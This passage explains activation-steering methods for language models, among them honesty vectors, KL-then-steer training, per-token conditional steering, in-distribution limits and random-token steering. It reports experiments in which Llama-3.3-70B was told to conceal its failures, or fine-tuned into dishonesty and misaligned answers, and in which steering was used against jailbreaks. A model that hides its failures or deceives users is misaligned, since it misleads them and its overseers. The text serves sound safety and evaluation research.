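An engineer can adjust the strength of steering in small steps, and steering can push the target effect further than a good prompt does. It also gives some protection when a customer or an attacker writes the prompt. In the honesty experiment by Herbster and colleagues, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) told Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its failures. The model's average honesty score was 24 out of 100 without steering, and between 62 and 77 with steering, depending on the method. With an honest system prompt and no steering, the score was 93, so an engineer who can change the prompt should start with that.

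The honesty vector also worked on problems that came from training rather than the prompt. Herbster and colleagues trained a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which made it less honest on unrelated questions. Its score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56% to 46%. Steering with the vector from the original model raised the score to 75–79%. On a wider test, the training had increased the share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%, and steering only reduced it to 21–24%.

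### Training the model to tolerate steering

If steering disturbs harmless requests, one remedy is to train the model so that it doesn't. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, developed an early version called KL-then-steer. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a steering vector at random from a collection, with a random positive or negative strength up to a set limit.
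2. Run the model with that vector on ordinary questions.
3. Change the weights, using LoRA, so that the steered model's next-token probabilities move closer to those of the original, unsteered model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence.

Some training steps leave out the steering vector to preserve the model's normal behaviour. After training, a classifier checks each request, and the software steers the model only when a request seems suspicious.

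This training could teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Steering still worked on jailbreaks, which Stickland and colleagues attribute to how different jailbreaks are from the ordinary questions used in training. If they are right, steering may no longer work on unwanted requests that read like ordinary questions.

On Llama-2-chat-7B, the best version of the method cut successful jailbreaks by 44%. It scored only 1.5% lower than the original model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4. Without the special training, steering strong enough to improve safety could lower the score by about one point out of 10. When both models were steered equally strongly against agreeing with a user's wrong answers, the trained model chose the suggested answer less often than the original and was right more often.

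The training matters because the classifier makes mistakes. Simple classifiers built on the activations of the model's lower layers performed poorly, so Stickland and colleagues settled on layer 20 of 32, the lowest at which the classifier recognised more than 60% of MT-Bench requests as safe. Using Llama Guard 2 instead roughly doubled the number of weights to load. MT-Bench at least tests written answers to varied questions. But the training also changes the model's weights, so a team has to check the trained model with steering turned off too.

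### Steering only the tokens that need it

Conditional steering, as Siu and colleagues tested it, makes one decision for a whole prompt. Herbster and colleagues decide for each token. They measure how far its activation lies along the honesty direction, call that number ρ, and compare it with a threshold m, which comes from a classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers. If ρ is above m, they leave the token alone. Otherwise, they use one of two rules:

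- **Target rule:** move ρ to a fixed value s, which is the average for honest answers plus α standard deviations.
- **Mirror rule:** add 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1, the activation ends up as far above the threshold as it was below it.

For example, suppose m = 2 and s = 5, and compare these rules with a fixed push of 4:

| Token's starting value ρ | After a fixed push | After the target rule | After the mirror rule, α = 1 |
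|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed push moves every token by the same amount, including one that was already on the right side. The target rule leaves that token alone but moves the token at 1.9 far, even though it was barely below the threshold. The mirror rule hardly moves the token at 1.9, so a misplaced threshold does more harm under the target rule than under the mirror rule.

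This happened in Llama-3.3-70B. Many neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the target rule gave them large, unnecessary pushes. The selected α of 36 made those pushes even larger by putting s far above the values typical of honest answers. These are the results at the selected strengths, with honesty, compassion and coherence scored out of 100.

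| Steering | Target score | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: fixed push | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty: target rule | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty: mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion: fixed push | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion: target rule | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion: mirror rule | 71 | 95 | 82% |

For honesty, the target rule did no better than the fixed push. Its target score was almost the same, and it caused a slightly larger loss of knowledge. Coherence was nearly the same across the three kinds of honesty steering, although their MMLU scores ranged from 66% to 79%, compared with 82% for the unsteered model.

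The mirror rule did the least damage but also had the lowest target scores, so we can't tell from these six results alone whether it has a better trade-off or is just a weaker edit. Two other findings favour it. It preserved scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval at every strength Herbster and colleagues tried, whereas the fixed push collapsed at high strengths. When they steered Qwen3.6-27B towards compassion, the mirror rule scored 78 and the fixed push 71, with equal coherence. For honesty in the same model, however, the fixed push scored 80 and the mirror rule 54.

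Checking each token adds almost no running time. For all three kinds of steering, the time per token was within about 1% of the unsteered model's.

### Keeping activations in their normal range

A push can also be limited by how far it would take an activation from those the model normally produces. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest strength that keeps each token's activation within the range typical of the target behaviour. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour, record the activations at the last token, and reduce them to a few main axes of variation. They then measure how far any activation lies from the centre of this group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given movement as larger along axes where the group varies little. The limit ε is the distance that 95% of the group falls within. For each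 token, the strength is

the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

The quadratic formula gives an exact solution. If no value of α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the value that brings it closest.

With a single axis, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the target group has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and 95% of it lies within 2 of the average. The largest allowed value is 6. If v has length 1, a token at 1 moves up by 5, a token at 5 moves up by 1, and a token at 7 moves down by 1.

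Vogels and colleagues tested this method in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights, on seven sets of questions about knowledge, spam and safety-related behaviour. Across all combinations of model and question set, its average rank for producing the target answers was 1.67, where 1 is best. The average rank was 1.93 for a method that steers only when a classifier predicts an error. For Contrastive Activation Addition, it was 2.52 at a fixed strength of 1.5 and 3.07 at a strength of 1. The comparison covers only these two fixed strengths, so a well-chosen strength for each model might have narrowed the gap.

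They judged the plausibility of free text by its perplexity, which can be low even when the text is repetitive. This remedy also doesn't address overlapping directions, because another behaviour can change while every activation stays within its normal range.

### Steering a random subset of tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which adds the steering vector at each token with probability p. They used directions from sparse autoencoders to make text from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B less toxic, or to make it express fear or sadness, and measured the results with a classifier.

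In Llama, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Emotions needed more, with 70% of tokens keeping over 75% of the effect. The results for Gemma show how much the task matters:

| Probability of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
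| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering a random half of the tokens gave about 90% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering nine-tenths of them, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Steering randomly chosen tokens outperformed a carefully written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and task, though in some cases only when it covered most of the tokens.

Perplexity and repetition both fell as the share of steered tokens fell. But Eshraghi and colleagues kept α the same throughout, so steering fewer tokens also meant steering less overall. Steering every token more weakly might have helped just as much. The formula from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which damage grows as Cα² at small strengths, suggests that it could even be better. If C = 0.01, steering half the tokens at α = 2 does damage of 0.04 at each of them, or 0.02 on average. Steering every token at α = 1 has the same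 average strength but does damage of only 0.01. This calculation assumes that damage at one token doesn't affect the next, which isn't quite true of text, so only a comparison at equal target effect could show which approach does less damage.

The quality checks were also weak. They used only perplexity under GPT-2, a small, old model, and counts of repeated word sequences. Neither people nor an LLM judge rated the text. One continuation from a half-steered model included the words "I have no idea what the current state of my own health", and the classifier gave it a 98% probability of expressing fear.

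All of these experiments also used three safeguards: restoring the activation to its original length, capping its movement along the steering direction, and penalising repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, the safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third, so using the coin flip without them could produce much worse text.

### Setting the strength

A common rule is to raise the strength until the text starts to break down, then choose a value just below that. Eshraghi and colleagues chose their strength, α, this way, using perplexity and repetition to find the limit. The rule gives the largest target effect within that limit, but losses of evidence, accuracy or safety may begin at much lower strengths. It is safer to decide how much target effect the product needs and use the weakest edit that reaches it.

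The layer and strength have to be searched for again with each model. In the coin-flip experiments, the chosen values of α were 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma. Herbster and colleagues got their best results at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama, and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. They suggest concentrating the search on the middle layers and using a small set of prompts, since results differ greatly between layers.

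A sensible order is to try several prompts first, and to edit the model only if none of them reaches the required effect within the limits on side effects. The next step is to test the edit with and without the best prompt. Braun and colleagues found that weak steering with a suitable prompt could match much stronger steering without one, but Auto Steer combined with a prompt had a weaker effect than Auto Steer alone in the 70B model. Each combination of edit and prompt therefore needs its own curve, and so does an edit with a correcting vector added.

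The final result should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the strength. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each strength on the full set of English test prompts, which may have made their English results too favourable. A team can avoid this by holding out a separate set of prompts that includes other languages and the jailbreaks that exposed the damage in the over-refusal experiments. If the chosen strength fails on that set and the team lowers it, they will need a third set for the final result, because the second has now been used for tuning.
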